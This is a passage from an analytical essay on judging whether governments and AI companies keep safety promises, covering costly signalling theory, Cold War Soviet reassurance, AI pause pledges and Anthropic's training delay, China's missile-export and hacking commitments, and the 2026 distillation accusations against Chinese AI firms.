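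Investigators disagree about how far the agencies gave the answer their government wanted. The commission found no evidence of political pressure, and analysts unanimously told it that pressure had never changed their judgements. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), an American think tank, thought the sudden shift in the 2002 estimate suggested, but didn't prove, undue influence from policymakers. It cited the vice president's repeated visits to CIA headquarters and officials' demands for raw intelligence. After the commission reported, the Carnegie Endowment (2005) pointed to an account deep in the commission's own report of two CIA analysts who lost their positions for "causing waves" after questioning Curveball's reliability.

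The analysts' denials are weak evidence, since people often don't notice that they are favouring a welcome conclusion and have little reason to admit it if they do. The removals are stronger evidence of pressure to conform inside the CIA, but they don't show that the pressure came from the White House.

Wishful thinking can also favour the accused. Officials who negotiated an AI agreement will want to believe it's working, just as companies that want to avoid restraint will want to hear that China is cheating. Overcorrecting for Iraq would be dangerous too, because the Soviet Union was running a biological weapons programme that many experts doubted existed. A better precaution is to have the people who estimate the probabilities finish before they learn which response their government prefers, and to protect any who report that a favoured source is unreliable.

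## Telling costly action from cheap signals

Governments and companies sign declarations, give speeches and appear at summits partly to convince others that they are sincere. These actions are usually weak evidence of their intentions, because a party that plans to break its promise can easily do the same. A costly signal is an action that shows intent because an insincere party would lose too much by taking it.

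### Why a signature is weak evidence

Signing the Seoul commitments or the White House Accord took little effort and brought good publicity, whether or not the company meant to keep its word. By December 2025, eight of the 20 Seoul signatories hadn't published the framework they had promised. If, say, 95% of sincere developers and 90% of insincere ones would sign such a commitment, then by Bayes' rule a signature would raise a verifier's confidence that a developer is sincere from 50% to only 51%.

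Rosenstock (2023) argues in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that a developer's statements about its ethics can't signal good intent on their own, because a company can make them without changing its behaviour. But a company that sends expensive signals may be unable to compete, so a developer that sends none may be sincere but under competitive pressure.

Summits have some value even when the speeches given there have none. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, class private diplomatic assurances as "cheap talk", but point out that regular meetings let governments negotiate costlier steps. The meetings also help each side find out whether the other believes its assurances.

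### Four kinds of costly signal

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways for leaders to make themselves believable. They can tie their hands, usually by making a promise so publicly that their own citizens would punish them for breaking it. Or they can sink costs, by spending money up front that they can't get back.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, observed that sunk costs and tied hands differ in whether the party pays now or later and in whether the cost depends on what it does next. Those differences allow four combinations, so Quek added the missing two, instalment costs and reducible costs. A party pays an instalment cost over time whatever happens, as with the upkeep of a nuclear base on an ally's territory. It pays a reducible cost up front but recovers it by doing what it said it would.

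| Signal | When the party pays | When it separates sincere from insincere parties | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | The penalty is larger than the gain from breaking the promise | A developer's contracts let customers claim damages if it skips its promised tests |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | The cost is more than an insincere party would pay to be believed, but less than a sincere party would | A developer pays for months of outside safety tests with no commercial use |
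| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | The payments add up to more than an insincere party would pay to be believed, and the party can't stop paying | A developer signs a ten-year contract, which it can't cancel, to host and pay outside evaluators |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | The amount it would lose is larger than the gain from breaking the promise | A government keeps AI chips in another country, which can seize them if it breaks the promise |

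Sunk costs are a poor signal of sincerity when an insincere party would gain more than a sincere one from being believed. Suppose a developer promises to pause, hoping its rival will believe it and pause too. The rival's pause is worth $5 billion to a sincere developer but $8 billion to an insincere one, which can secretly train its next model while the rival waits. Paying $6 billion to look sincere would then make sense only for the insincere developer, and any cost high enough to deter it would also deter the sincere one.

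A refundable deposit of $10 billion would work better. The sincere developer would get its money back, and the insincere one would lose more than it hoped to gain, but only if somebody discovered the breach. With a 25% chance of detection, the insincere developer would expect to lose only $2.5 billion, which isn't enough to discourage it. Unlike sunk costs, tying hands and reducible costs therefore depend on the verification methods described in earlier sections.

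A large enough penalty can also make even an insincere party keep its promise, but penalties that large are hard to find. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that find signs of public punishment for leaders who back down, but the evidence that this punishment is usually severe enough to bind them is weaker.

Quek tested each kind of signal in experiments with 1,707 American adults, who read about a country that threatened war over territory. The country had attached a cost of 0, 2 or 10 to its threat, on a scale where 10 was extremely costly. Sunk costs, tied hands and instalments made the threat more believable only when the cost was high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. The experiments used threats by imaginary countries, so the results may not apply to promises of restraint, but they suggest that token sacrifices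 often achieve nothing.

### If the party grows stronger or changes its mind

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would never use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two difficulties, which also affect promises between developers.

One difficulty with penalties is the power shift problem. A penalty still has to hurt after the party that made the promise has become much stronger. A deposit of $100 billion is a lot of money for any government today, but it might be trivial for a country whose economy had grown many times over because of AI. Other countries might no longer be able to punish that country, and it might take the deposit back by force.

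The other is the type shift problem, which is that intentions change. Governments replace their officials, companies replace their executives, and people who gain a great deal of power may start to want different things. A costly signal sent in 2026 is evidence of what the leaders wanted then, and may not show what they or their successors want later.

Sunk costs and instalments do little about either problem. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about reducible costs, and suggest that the United States could keep many AI chips in a country it doesn't control. American companies would use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its commitments. The arrangement could last indefinitely because the chips stay useful in the meantime. With a cash deposit, a party could wait until the money was returned and then break its promise. Patell and Guest admit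 that their proposal is far outside what American policymakers would consider today.

The United States could also try to make its promise impossible to break, for example by building AI systems that can't help attack another country. Nobody knows how to do this reliably, and rivals would still have to check that it had no secret systems without the restriction.

The problem is easier if rivals aren't sure that a decisive lead is possible, or expect to catch up eventually. A promise then only has to be believable until the balance of power can change, so several weak measures together might be enough.

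### Building trust in small steps

If two rivals badly distrust each other, neither will start with a large sacrifice. Kydd (2000) showed that they can still build trust if a sincere party is willing to risk more for cooperation than an insincere one. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) explains a version of the theory in which two parties each decide twice whether to cooperate, first on a small issue and then on a large one. Their payoffs on the large issue are as follows.

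| What happens | Payoff to a sincere party | Payoff to an insincere party |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It cheats and the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both cheat | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and the other cheats | −1 | −1 |

Sincere and insincere parties lose equally when the other side cheats them, but only the insincere party prefers cheating to mutual cooperation. Suppose each side thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is sincere, and the small issue is worth half as much as the large one. A sincere party will cooperate on the large issue only with a partner that cooperated on the small one. It expects to gain 0.2 over both rounds by cooperating on the small issue and 0.1 by cheating, so it cooperates. An insincere party expects to gain 0.1 by cooperating and 0.2 by cheating, so it cheats on the small issue and reveals that it is insincere.

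The first step has to be the right size. Let *t* be the chance that the other side is sincere. If *t* is below one half, these payoffs imply that the small issue has to be worth between 2*t* and 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*) times as much as the large one. If *t* is 20%, that is between 40% and 67%. If the small issue is worth less, an insincere party will cooperate on it to cheat on the large one. If it is worth more, even a sincere party won't take the risk. If *t* is 10%, the range is only 20% to 25%, so the rivals have to start smaller and have less room for error.

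Yoder and Haynes had people play this game in a laboratory. Sincere players identified each other best when the first issue had intermediate stakes, as the theory predicts, but the effect was much weaker than predicted. Even the best signals left players quite uncertain, and low initial trust made cooperation harder than it should have been.

The United States and China might start by each letting the other put a power meter on one declared inference site, which seems about the right size for a first step. Swapping test results for models anyone can already download would be too small a step, because a government planning to cheat would lose nothing by it. Opening their best training clusters to each other's inspectors would be too large, since a visit could lead to the theft of a model.

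### Gorbachev's nuclear test moratorium

In July 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that his country would stop testing nuclear weapons for five months, starting on the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He invited the United States to stop too. According to Time, the Reagan administration dismissed the offer as propaganda.

There were some good reasons to doubt the Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests. The Soviet Union had completed an important series of tests shortly before, as the Los Angeles Times (1986) pointed out in an editorial, so it would lose little by a short break, and it could start testing again whenever it liked. The White House said in a December 1985 statement (Reagan Library, 1985) that the Soviet Union had ended an earlier moratorium with about 40 explosions in a few weeks.

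That month Gorbachev offered to admit American inspectors if the United States joined the testing moratorium. Time reported that the administration suddenly began to listen, because Soviet governments had refused such inspections for 25 years. Opening military sites was a bigger sacrifice than pausing tests. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Offer to Open Test Sites* reported that the administration still refused to link inspections to a moratorium.

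The White House had another reason to refuse besides the weakness of the signal. It said the United States had to keep testing to make sure its weapons worked, so it would probably have rejected a sincere offer as well. In April 1986 Gorbachev complained to visiting members of Congress that people kept calling Soviet proposals propaganda. "Why not test his intentions by accepting our proposal?" he asked, referring to himself, according to the National Security Archive.

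The Soviet Union also gave up more the longer the moratorium lasted. Gorbachev extended it repeatedly, and by August 1986 the Soviet Union had gone a year without a test while the United States continued its own. According to a document in the Reagan Library (1986), American government analysts thought the latest extension was aimed mainly at Reagan's Western critics, but they also noted that Gorbachev was making unusual efforts to justify it to the Soviet public and might be under pressure at home to resume testing. An official who had reasonably called the moratorium propaganda in July 1985 should have taken it more seriously a year later.

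### The troop cuts of December 1988

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw some of its forces from Eastern Europe, without asking for anything in return. *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen 2021), a study of nine Soviet attempts to reassure the United States, describes how much this surprised American intelligence. Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's Soviet analysis, told senators that anyone predicting such a cut a week earlier would have been called crazy. His analysts had struggled to get others to consider a cut a tenth as large.

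Bowen argues that American officials believed Soviet signals when they could see the Soviet leader risking his own position. Much of the Soviet leadership and the armed forces opposed defence cuts. Gorbachev got their agreement to the general plan by leaving out the numbers, which made the announcement even riskier for him.

The incoming president, George H. W. Bush, and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, accepted that Gorbachev meant what he said about the cuts, but they still doubted Soviet intentions. One reason was that Gorbachev had taken such a risk that hardliners might remove him and reverse the policy. This was the type shift problem, and the worry was reasonable, since hardliners did attempt a coup in August 1991. In September 1989 Bush signed a directive calling for Soviet military changes "which can only be reversed at great cost". The next month, American intelligence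 confirmed that the withdrawals from Eastern Europe were going ahead as promised and would significantly weaken the Soviet forces there.

### Why the troop cuts were more convincing

The moratorium began as a short pause that the Soviet Union could end in a day, and Gorbachev later made it conditional on American restraint. The troop cuts were unconditional and would take a long time to undo. They also reduced the Soviet Union's main military advantage in Europe, and American intelligence could verify them.

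Cost wasn't the only difference, though. By the end of 1988, Reagan and Gorbachev had held several summits and signed a treaty eliminating a class of missiles, and Soviet troops were leaving Afghanistan. American officials might have believed a moratorium too if Gorbachev had announced it then, so the comparison fits the theory but doesn't prove it.

An earlier Soviet cut shows that even a real sacrifice can fail to reassure a rival if it doesn't give up something the rival fears. In January 1960 Nikita Khrushchev announced a large reduction in troops. Bowen found that American officials largely accepted his figures and knew that he was confronting his own military. But Khrushchev was relying on nuclear missiles instead of troops, and the missiles worried the officials most.

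### Pause pledges that depend on rivals

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute found that all of these statements were conditional on several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time, on identical terms that each company could verify.

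Gorbachev made a similar promise in March 1986, that the Soviet Union wouldn't test nuclear weapons until the United States did, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won't Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn't*. But he had already stopped testing, whereas the AI companies hadn't stopped anything. A company can make a conditional pledge without giving anything up if it expects its rivals to refuse.

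A sincere company would also worry about pausing alone, so the condition doesn't prove bad faith. Rivals could test a company's sincerity by accepting the condition, as Gorbachev suggested. They can't do that yet, because the companies haven't said what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. A company that published those terms would risk a rival agreeing to them, so publishing them would itself be modest evidence of sincerity.

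### Pledges that companies weakened

By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached their own danger limits. Some now made pausing depend on what their competitors did.

Those pledges were meant to tie the companies' hands, but the retreat shows that they did so only loosely. The institute's reviewers criticised the companies for changing the terms of their pledges, but the same index still gave Anthropic the highest grade of any company, a C+, as it had six months earlier. The penalty in that index was therefore small, at least for Anthropic. A verifier should give little weight to any new unilateral pledge if embarrassment is the only penalty for breaking it.

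The companies may have made the pledges sincerely, then weakened them because competition made them too hard to keep. That is another case of changed intentions, and it matters to a rival as much as dishonesty would.

### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. He said Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment.

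Anthropic's delay is better evidence than a conditional pledge, because Anthropic acted without waiting for anyone else. But *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay. The estimate measures the effect on safety, not what Anthropic gave up, but an insincere company could probably also accept a delay with so little effect.

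It would also be hard for the Chinese government to check. Outsiders can't tell when Anthropic would otherwise have started training, or what its chips are doing instead. And better security protects Anthropic's models from theft, including by Chinese spies, so the company has a reason to pay for it apart from restraint.

Amodei also said that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. This is an instalment cost, because the delay recurs with every model. But he described the wait as an experiment, and Anthropic can end it at any time. The wait will be more convincing if Anthropic keeps to it when a competitor is about to overtake the company.

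### Beijing's reading of American calls to slow down

Amodei first called for a slowdown on 12 September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk quickly backed him. Two days later the state-owned newspaper China Daily called this a "coordinated play" to hold back Chinese AI, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. China's foreign ministry warned more generally that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance, CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reported.

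Chinese state media also compared the companies' words with their actions. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) argued that the companies were speeding up their expansion of computing power, development of new models and preparations to sell shares. This is a fair test, and the companies did badly on it in September. Anthropic's delay two months later partly answers the criticism.

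Amodei wrote that he wanted to keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). He regards a Chinese lead as dangerous. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* reported that he told CBS News the "toughest dilemma" in his slowdown proposal was what to do if China didn't slow down too. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown altogether, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

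Amodei could be sincere about the danger and also want American companies to win. But a slowdown combined with tighter chip controls is designed to preserve the American lead, which is what China fears. Like Khrushchev's troop cut, such a slowdown may involve a real sacrifice without reassuring the other side. China would find an American offer far more convincing if it narrowed the lead, for example by relaxing some chip controls in return for inspections, but that offer would be much harder to get through Congress.

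Some Chinese commentary goes too far in the other direction. The experts quoted in Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026) say that Americans who want to slow AI development and those who refuse to are both trying to contain China. If both positions count as proof of the same motive, neither is evidence for it. American analysts made the same mistake about Iraq when they treated both its denials and its openness as signs of guilt.

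### China's own safety measures

According to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*, a Chinese standards body published the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 on 14 September, the day of the China Daily editorial, and the framework covers the same concern Amodei raised about AI systems improving themselves. The framework is only guidance, so publishing it required little of the government, but it shows that officials in both countries can describe the danger in similar terms.

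China has new safety bodies, including the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and a Beijing laboratory for research on safe AI. Setting them up is a sunk cost and running them is an instalment cost. Neither cost is likely to burden a government that is also pushing AI into every industry. An observer would learn more from what these bodies are allowed to do than from their existence, for example whether they can publish a bad result about a leading Chinese company or delay a release.

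China's planned mandatory national standard for AI agent safety could be more significant. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. But officials are still drafting it and could abandon it without losing anything. Once in force, the standard would be costly for Chinese developers if regulators enforced it even when it delayed an important product.

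In 2023 Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the government finished its rules on generative AI, even though American competitors were already selling chatbots. This shows that the Chinese government can make its developers wait. It is weaker evidence that the government would do so over a danger to other countries, because Chinese tests of AI models have mostly concerned political content and social issues.

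These measures are mainly for a domestic audience, which makes them weak as promises to the United States. But that audience also makes them less likely to be for show, since a government has little reason to burden its own companies just to impress foreigners. They are reasonable evidence that Chinese officials take loss of control seriously, but almost no evidence of whether China would accept a limit on its most advanced models.

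### Questions to ask about a new announcement

1. What has the party already given up, and how quickly could it get it back?
2. Would a party that planned to break the promise have made the same announcement?
3. Does the promise depend on what a rival does, and if so, are the terms clear enough for the rival to accept?
4. Does the party give up anything that its rivals fear?
5. Can its rivals see whether it has done what it announced?
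6. Who inside the company or government loses out, and could they reverse the decision?
7. Would breaking the promise still be expensive if the party pulled far ahead?

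## Selective cooperation by states and companies

Cooperation on one AI issue often doesn't extend to others. In November 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that, days before the two met, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to AI chips. The United States had never promised to relax those limits, so tightening them broke no commitment. But an observer who took the military agreement as a sign that relations were improving generally would have been wrong.

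### Why good conduct on one issue says little about another

Suppose a verifier thinks a foreign government is equally likely to be principled or selective. A principled government keeps 90% of its promises, whether or not they suit it. A selective one keeps 90% of the promises that suit it, but only 20% of those that don't. Before seeing how the government behaves, the verifier should put the chance that it will keep an unwelcome promise at 55%, the average of 90% and 20%.

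If the government keeps a promise that suits it, the estimated chance that it will keep an unwelcome one stays at 55%, because a principled government and an unprincipled one would both have kept the promise that suited them. If it keeps an unwelcome promise, the chance that it is principled rises from 50% to 82%, and the chance that it will keep the next unwelcome one rises to 77%. In practice, it is hard to know which promises are unwelcome, because governments rarely admit it.

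Keeping one promise is better evidence that a state or company will keep another when the two involve the same people and similar sacrifices. A company that thoroughly tests whether its models can help with biological weapons probably also tests whether they can help with hacking, because one team may do both. A government's sharing of incident reports is much weaker evidence that it will stop its companies from stealing trade secrets.

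Bad conduct on one issue is also a poor guide to conduct on others. American agencies have accused Zhipu of copying American models, but the company is also developing a release policy with Concordia AI. Lee and Hedlin describe this early framework in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. It would sort models into green, yellow and red zones. Zhipu would release green models in full, release yellow ones in stages or keep their weights private during evaluation, and hold back red ones pending review. The copying accusation, even if true, is no reason to expect Zhipu to ignore the framework.

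### Did the state choose the breach, tolerate it or lose control?

When a company breaks a promise, its government may have ordered or helped it to do so, known and done little, or tried to stop it and failed. Sanctions on the government make sense if it chose the breach. If it lacked the means to prevent the breach, sanctions are useless, and training its inspectors might achieve more.

| Evidence | The state chose it | The state tolerated it | The state couldn't control the company |
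|---|---|---|---|
| Before the breach | Orders, state money or state staff | Warnings that officials ignored | No sign that officials knew, or failed attempts to stop it |
| After a rival supplies names and details | Denial, while the work continues or moves to another company | Promises to investigate, with few results | Raids, prosecutions or requests for help |
| Repeat offenders | Protection or rewards | Left alone | Punished when caught |
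| The state's grip on similar companies | Strong | Strong on issues it cares about | Weak even on issues it cares about |

A government's reaction to a specific complaint is usually the most useful evidence, because the government can no longer plead ignorance. But a detailed complaint can expose its source, so intelligence agencies often prefer a vague one, even though vague complaints are easy to ignore. The reaction can also mislead, since a government might prosecute a minor employee to protect the officials who gave the order.

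How long a state has failed to stop its companies also matters. Vann Van Diepen, a former American official who worked on missile proliferation, accepted that the Chinese state might not be sponsoring its companies' missile-related sales. But he said China hadn't made the effort to stop them, and that after 20 years of this, "over time it becomes a choice".

### China's missile-export promises, 1991–2002

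Van Diepen was describing a dispute that began with the Missile Technology Control Regime, a set of voluntary export guidelines from 1987. The guidelines restrict exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, and an annex lists the technology that participants should control. China isn't a member but has promised several times to follow the guidelines.

| Date | What China promised or did | What it gained or wanted |
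|---|---|---|
| November 1991 and February 1992 | Tentatively promised to follow the guidelines | The United States lifted sanctions it had imposed in 1991 |
| October 1994 | Reaffirmed the promise in a joint statement | The United States lifted sanctions it had imposed in 1993 |
| November 2000 | Promised not to help any country develop missiles able to deliver nuclear weapons, and to issue export rules | The United States waived sanctions over past transfers to Pakistan and Iran |
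| August 2002 | Published the rules and a control list | A summit between the two presidents was two months away |

Both countries left the meaning of the early promises unclear. Kan (2015), in *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, traces one argument over whether China had accepted the annex. In 1996 the State Department said China's commitment covered both the guidelines and the annex. By 2000, according to a Senate committee, the department had told Congress that China had agreed only to the guidelines. Many of the disputed exports were components and technical help, so whether China had broken its word depended heavily on whether it had accepted the annex.

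The main early dispute was over the M-11, a short-range missile that China supplied to Pakistan. Its advertised range was just under 300 kilometres, but it could fly further with a lighter payload. The 1994 statement closed this loophole by counting a missile's inherent capability. American intelligence agencies came to believe that Pakistan had received complete M-11s, but the State Department avoided a formal finding for years, partly because a finding would have required heavy sanctions under American law. The lack of a finding was therefore weak evidence that China had complied.

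Problems with the 2000 promise also emerged quickly. In September 2001 the United States sanctioned a Chinese company, China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation, over missile-related sales to Pakistan. China denied the accusation. China also took 21 months to publish the export rules it had promised "as soon as possible".

Chinese officials complained in turn that the United States demanded strict compliance with a loose missile promise while interpreting its own promise on arms sales to Taiwan generously. In a 1982 joint communiqué, the United States had said it would not raise the level of these sales and intended to reduce them gradually. In 1992, President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighter aircraft to Taiwan. American officials argued that Taiwan needed to replace ageing aircraft.

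### What improved and what didn't

China's government chose to export nuclear and missile goods in the 1980s, but its conduct has since changed. A 1983 American intelligence estimate, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026), found that the State Council had told ministries in late 1979 to sell surplus goods to earn foreign currency. Iran Watch, which tracks Iran's weapons programmes, notes that new, state-directed firms led the nuclear and missile trade of that period. Official American sources now indicate that the Chinese government has ended its direct involvement in such transfers.

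The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Assessing Chinese Nonproliferation Policy* finds that China made progress in joining treaties, making promises to the United States about missiles and passing export-control rules at home. These are all commitments or rules, which are easier to adopt than to follow. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of his book *Reluctant Restraint*, Evan Medeiros argues that American diplomacy played a large part in changing what China did as well as what it signed.

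The improvement also varied by customer. *China's Arms Sales*, a study of the motives behind the exports, found that China had shown restraint towards Iran and Iraq but had given Pakistan the most extensive help with weapons of mass destruction, apparently including a nuclear weapon design. China had a strategic reason to treat Pakistan differently, since a strong Pakistan ties down India. Its good conduct towards Iraq was therefore a poor guide to what it would do for Pakistan. The restraint towards Iran was also incomplete, because Chinese companies kept supplying the Iranian missile programme.

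Private and semi-private trade was the hardest to change. Kan describes a shift from selling hardware towards more ambiguous technical assistance, which is harder to detect and classify. The United States responded by sanctioning named companies and people, some of them repeatedly. Critics objected that this punished the sellers but not the government.

These later sales may not all have the same explanation. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency testified in 2004 that "in some cases" Chinese companies had acted without their government's knowledge, which Kan points out implies that the government did know about others. In 2022 the United States gave China details of several missile-related cases and asked it to investigate. Most were still unresolved when the State Department reported on them the following year. American sanctions on Chinese suppliers to Iran's missile programme continued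 into 2025.

On this evidence, toleration is the best explanation for many of the recent cases. Ignorance can't explain inaction on cases that American officials had described in detail. Some sales may still have been beyond the state's control, because much of the trade involves goods with ordinary civilian uses. The United States has a similar problem with AI chips, which reach China despite its export controls. But The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) reports that American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with helping to send restricted chips to China. He has pleaded not guilty. A verifier would expect prosecutions like this from a government that was trying to stop the trade.

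Nearly all the evidence against China comes from the American government, which also decides whom to sanction. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 and 2025 editions of the State Department's main compliance report don't address Chinese missile transfers. Another State Department report covered them in both years, so the omission doesn't mean the transfers stopped.

### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

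In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. This wording clearly covers theft that a state directs, but it is much less clear whether it covers theft that a state merely tolerates, since a government that ignores a hacker may not be "supporting" one. The two governments also agreed to respond to each other's requests for help with investigations, which gave each a way to test whether the other was trying to comply.

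The agreement did not cover ordinary spying. Earlier that year the United States had discovered the theft of personnel records on more than 20 million people from a federal agency, and American officials blamed China. Because the records were useful for intelligence rather than business, stealing them would not have broken the new promise.

The best-known evidence of compliance is *Red Line Drawn*, a June 2016 report by the American security company FireEye. FireEye tracked 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It counted about 60 network break-ins by these groups in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. Someone who saw only those two figures might conclude that the agreement had almost ended the problem.

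But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye suggested several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of Chinese hacking, and action by the American government, which had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014. If the decline would have continued without the agreement, the agreement had little effect.

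American pressure may still explain the decline in break-ins. The United States brought charges in 2014 and threatened sanctions in August 2015, both before the agreement, and the same pressure may have led Xi to sign it. The decline would then be evidence that China responded to pressure, not that it felt bound by a promise. Press reports that China arrested several hackers at American request shortly before the summit fit this explanation, and suggest that the state could control at least some of them.

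FireEye could also count only the break-ins it detected. Between the agreement and June 2016, it saw 13 groups break into company networks in the United States, Europe and Japan, and it noted that Chinese hackers were becoming more focused and skilful. Some of the decline may therefore be due to hackers hiding their break-ins better.

American officials later concluded that the theft had resumed or had never stopped. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative reported that China was still using hacking to obtain commercial secrets. That November a senior National Security Agency official, Rob Joyce, said China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits. In December the Justice Department charged two men with a long hacking campaign against technology companies and their service providers. It alleged that they had worked with a regional office of China's Ministry of State Security, which,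 if true, would mean the state itself chose to break the agreement.

In a less clear case from 2017, American prosecutors charged three people linked to Boyusec, a security company in Guangzhou, with hacking firms including Siemens. The prosecutors didn't accuse the Chinese government, although outside researchers had connected Boyusec to the same ministry. A verifier could not have told from the charges alone whether the state had ordered the theft, tolerated it or known nothing about it.

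China denied the 2018 accusations and replied that the United States was itself a large-scale hacker. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden supported the general point, showing that the National Security Agency had broken into the servers of the Chinese company Huawei. American officials answered that they spied for national security and didn't pass secrets to American companies. The 2015 agreement made the same distinction. It banned hacking to help companies, which the United States accused China of, but permitted the national security spying that the United States admitted to. Accepting these terms was a real concession by China, and they were easy for the American government to keep.

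Whether China appeared to keep its promise therefore depends on the date. In 2016, it was reasonable to say that commercial hacking had fallen sharply and that it was unclear how much the agreement had contributed. By the end of 2018, after a trade war had begun and relations had worsened, the American evidence pointed to a breach. A verifier who judged the promise kept in 2016 and never checked again would have missed this evidence.

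### What rivals can safely share about AI safety

Rivals that distrust each other will prefer to cooperate on AI where it exposes them least. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) asked whether joint research in four areas could make everyone's AI more dangerous, help the rival catch up, reveal national secrets or give the rival a chance to do harm.

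| Area | How easy to share | Main danger | A safer way to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI systems | Easier | A rival learns about hardware, or plants a back door that lets it fake compliance | Develop the tools openly and reward people who find flaws |
| Shared protocols and best practices | Easier | Governments push standards that favour their own companies | Write down what both sides already know |
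| Shared computers and research software | Harder | A rival uses them to build more capable or harmful systems | Begin with software for running tests |
| Methods for testing models | Harder | A test teaches a rival how to get dangerous performance out of a model | Begin with less sensitive abilities and the reliability of tests |

These are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and they vary within each area. Bucknall and colleagues don't advise against cooperation in the harder areas. They left the benefits of each area for future work, so an area that is easier to share may not be more useful.

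Cold War rivals shared safety technology when the reduced risk of accidental war outweighed the risk of revealing secrets. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets.

ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports Bessent's plan to exchange good practice on evaluating models before release. How risky this is would depend on what the two governments share. They could compare when companies should test and who should see the results fairly safely, but sharing the prompts that bring out a model's best hacking performance would be much riskier.

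Experts disagree about where to begin. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* suggests that chemical, biological and nuclear misuse may be the easiest subject to start with, because neither government wants such abilities to spread to others. Bucknall and colleagues warn that tests in these fields can involve sensitive national security information. Both points can be right, since the governments could agree on which results are alarming enough to report without showing each other the tests.

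Joint research is poor evidence of compliance in other areas. A government could help design an effective inspection tool and then refuse to let anyone install it.

### The accusation that Chinese companies copied American models

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of copying American models through distillation, a common technique in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies allege that the six companies extracted billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) over millions of requests. The companies allegedly used intermediaries called "transfer stations" to get around the American developers' ban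 on users in China. Moonshot allegedly used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

A verifier should first ask which safety promise this would break. The accusation may be serious, and distillation of this kind violates the American companies' terms of use, but none of the five sets of commitments described at the start clearly prohibits it. Zhipu and MiniMax have both signed the Seoul commitments, in which they promised to manage severe risks, not to refrain from copying other companies' models.

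AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* noted that the agencies gave more detail than earlier American accusations had, including lists of the models copied. The agencies didn't publish the account records or network data that would let outsiders check the claims, and *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, complained that they had offered no evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar accusations, but if the agencies relied on those companies' records, the accusations are not independent of each other.

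The agencies' dates for the copying conflict with their list of copied models. They say DeepSeek did the copying for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have made a drafting error or merged several campaigns. The conflict is a reason to doubt the details about DeepSeek, but not enough to reject the whole accusation.

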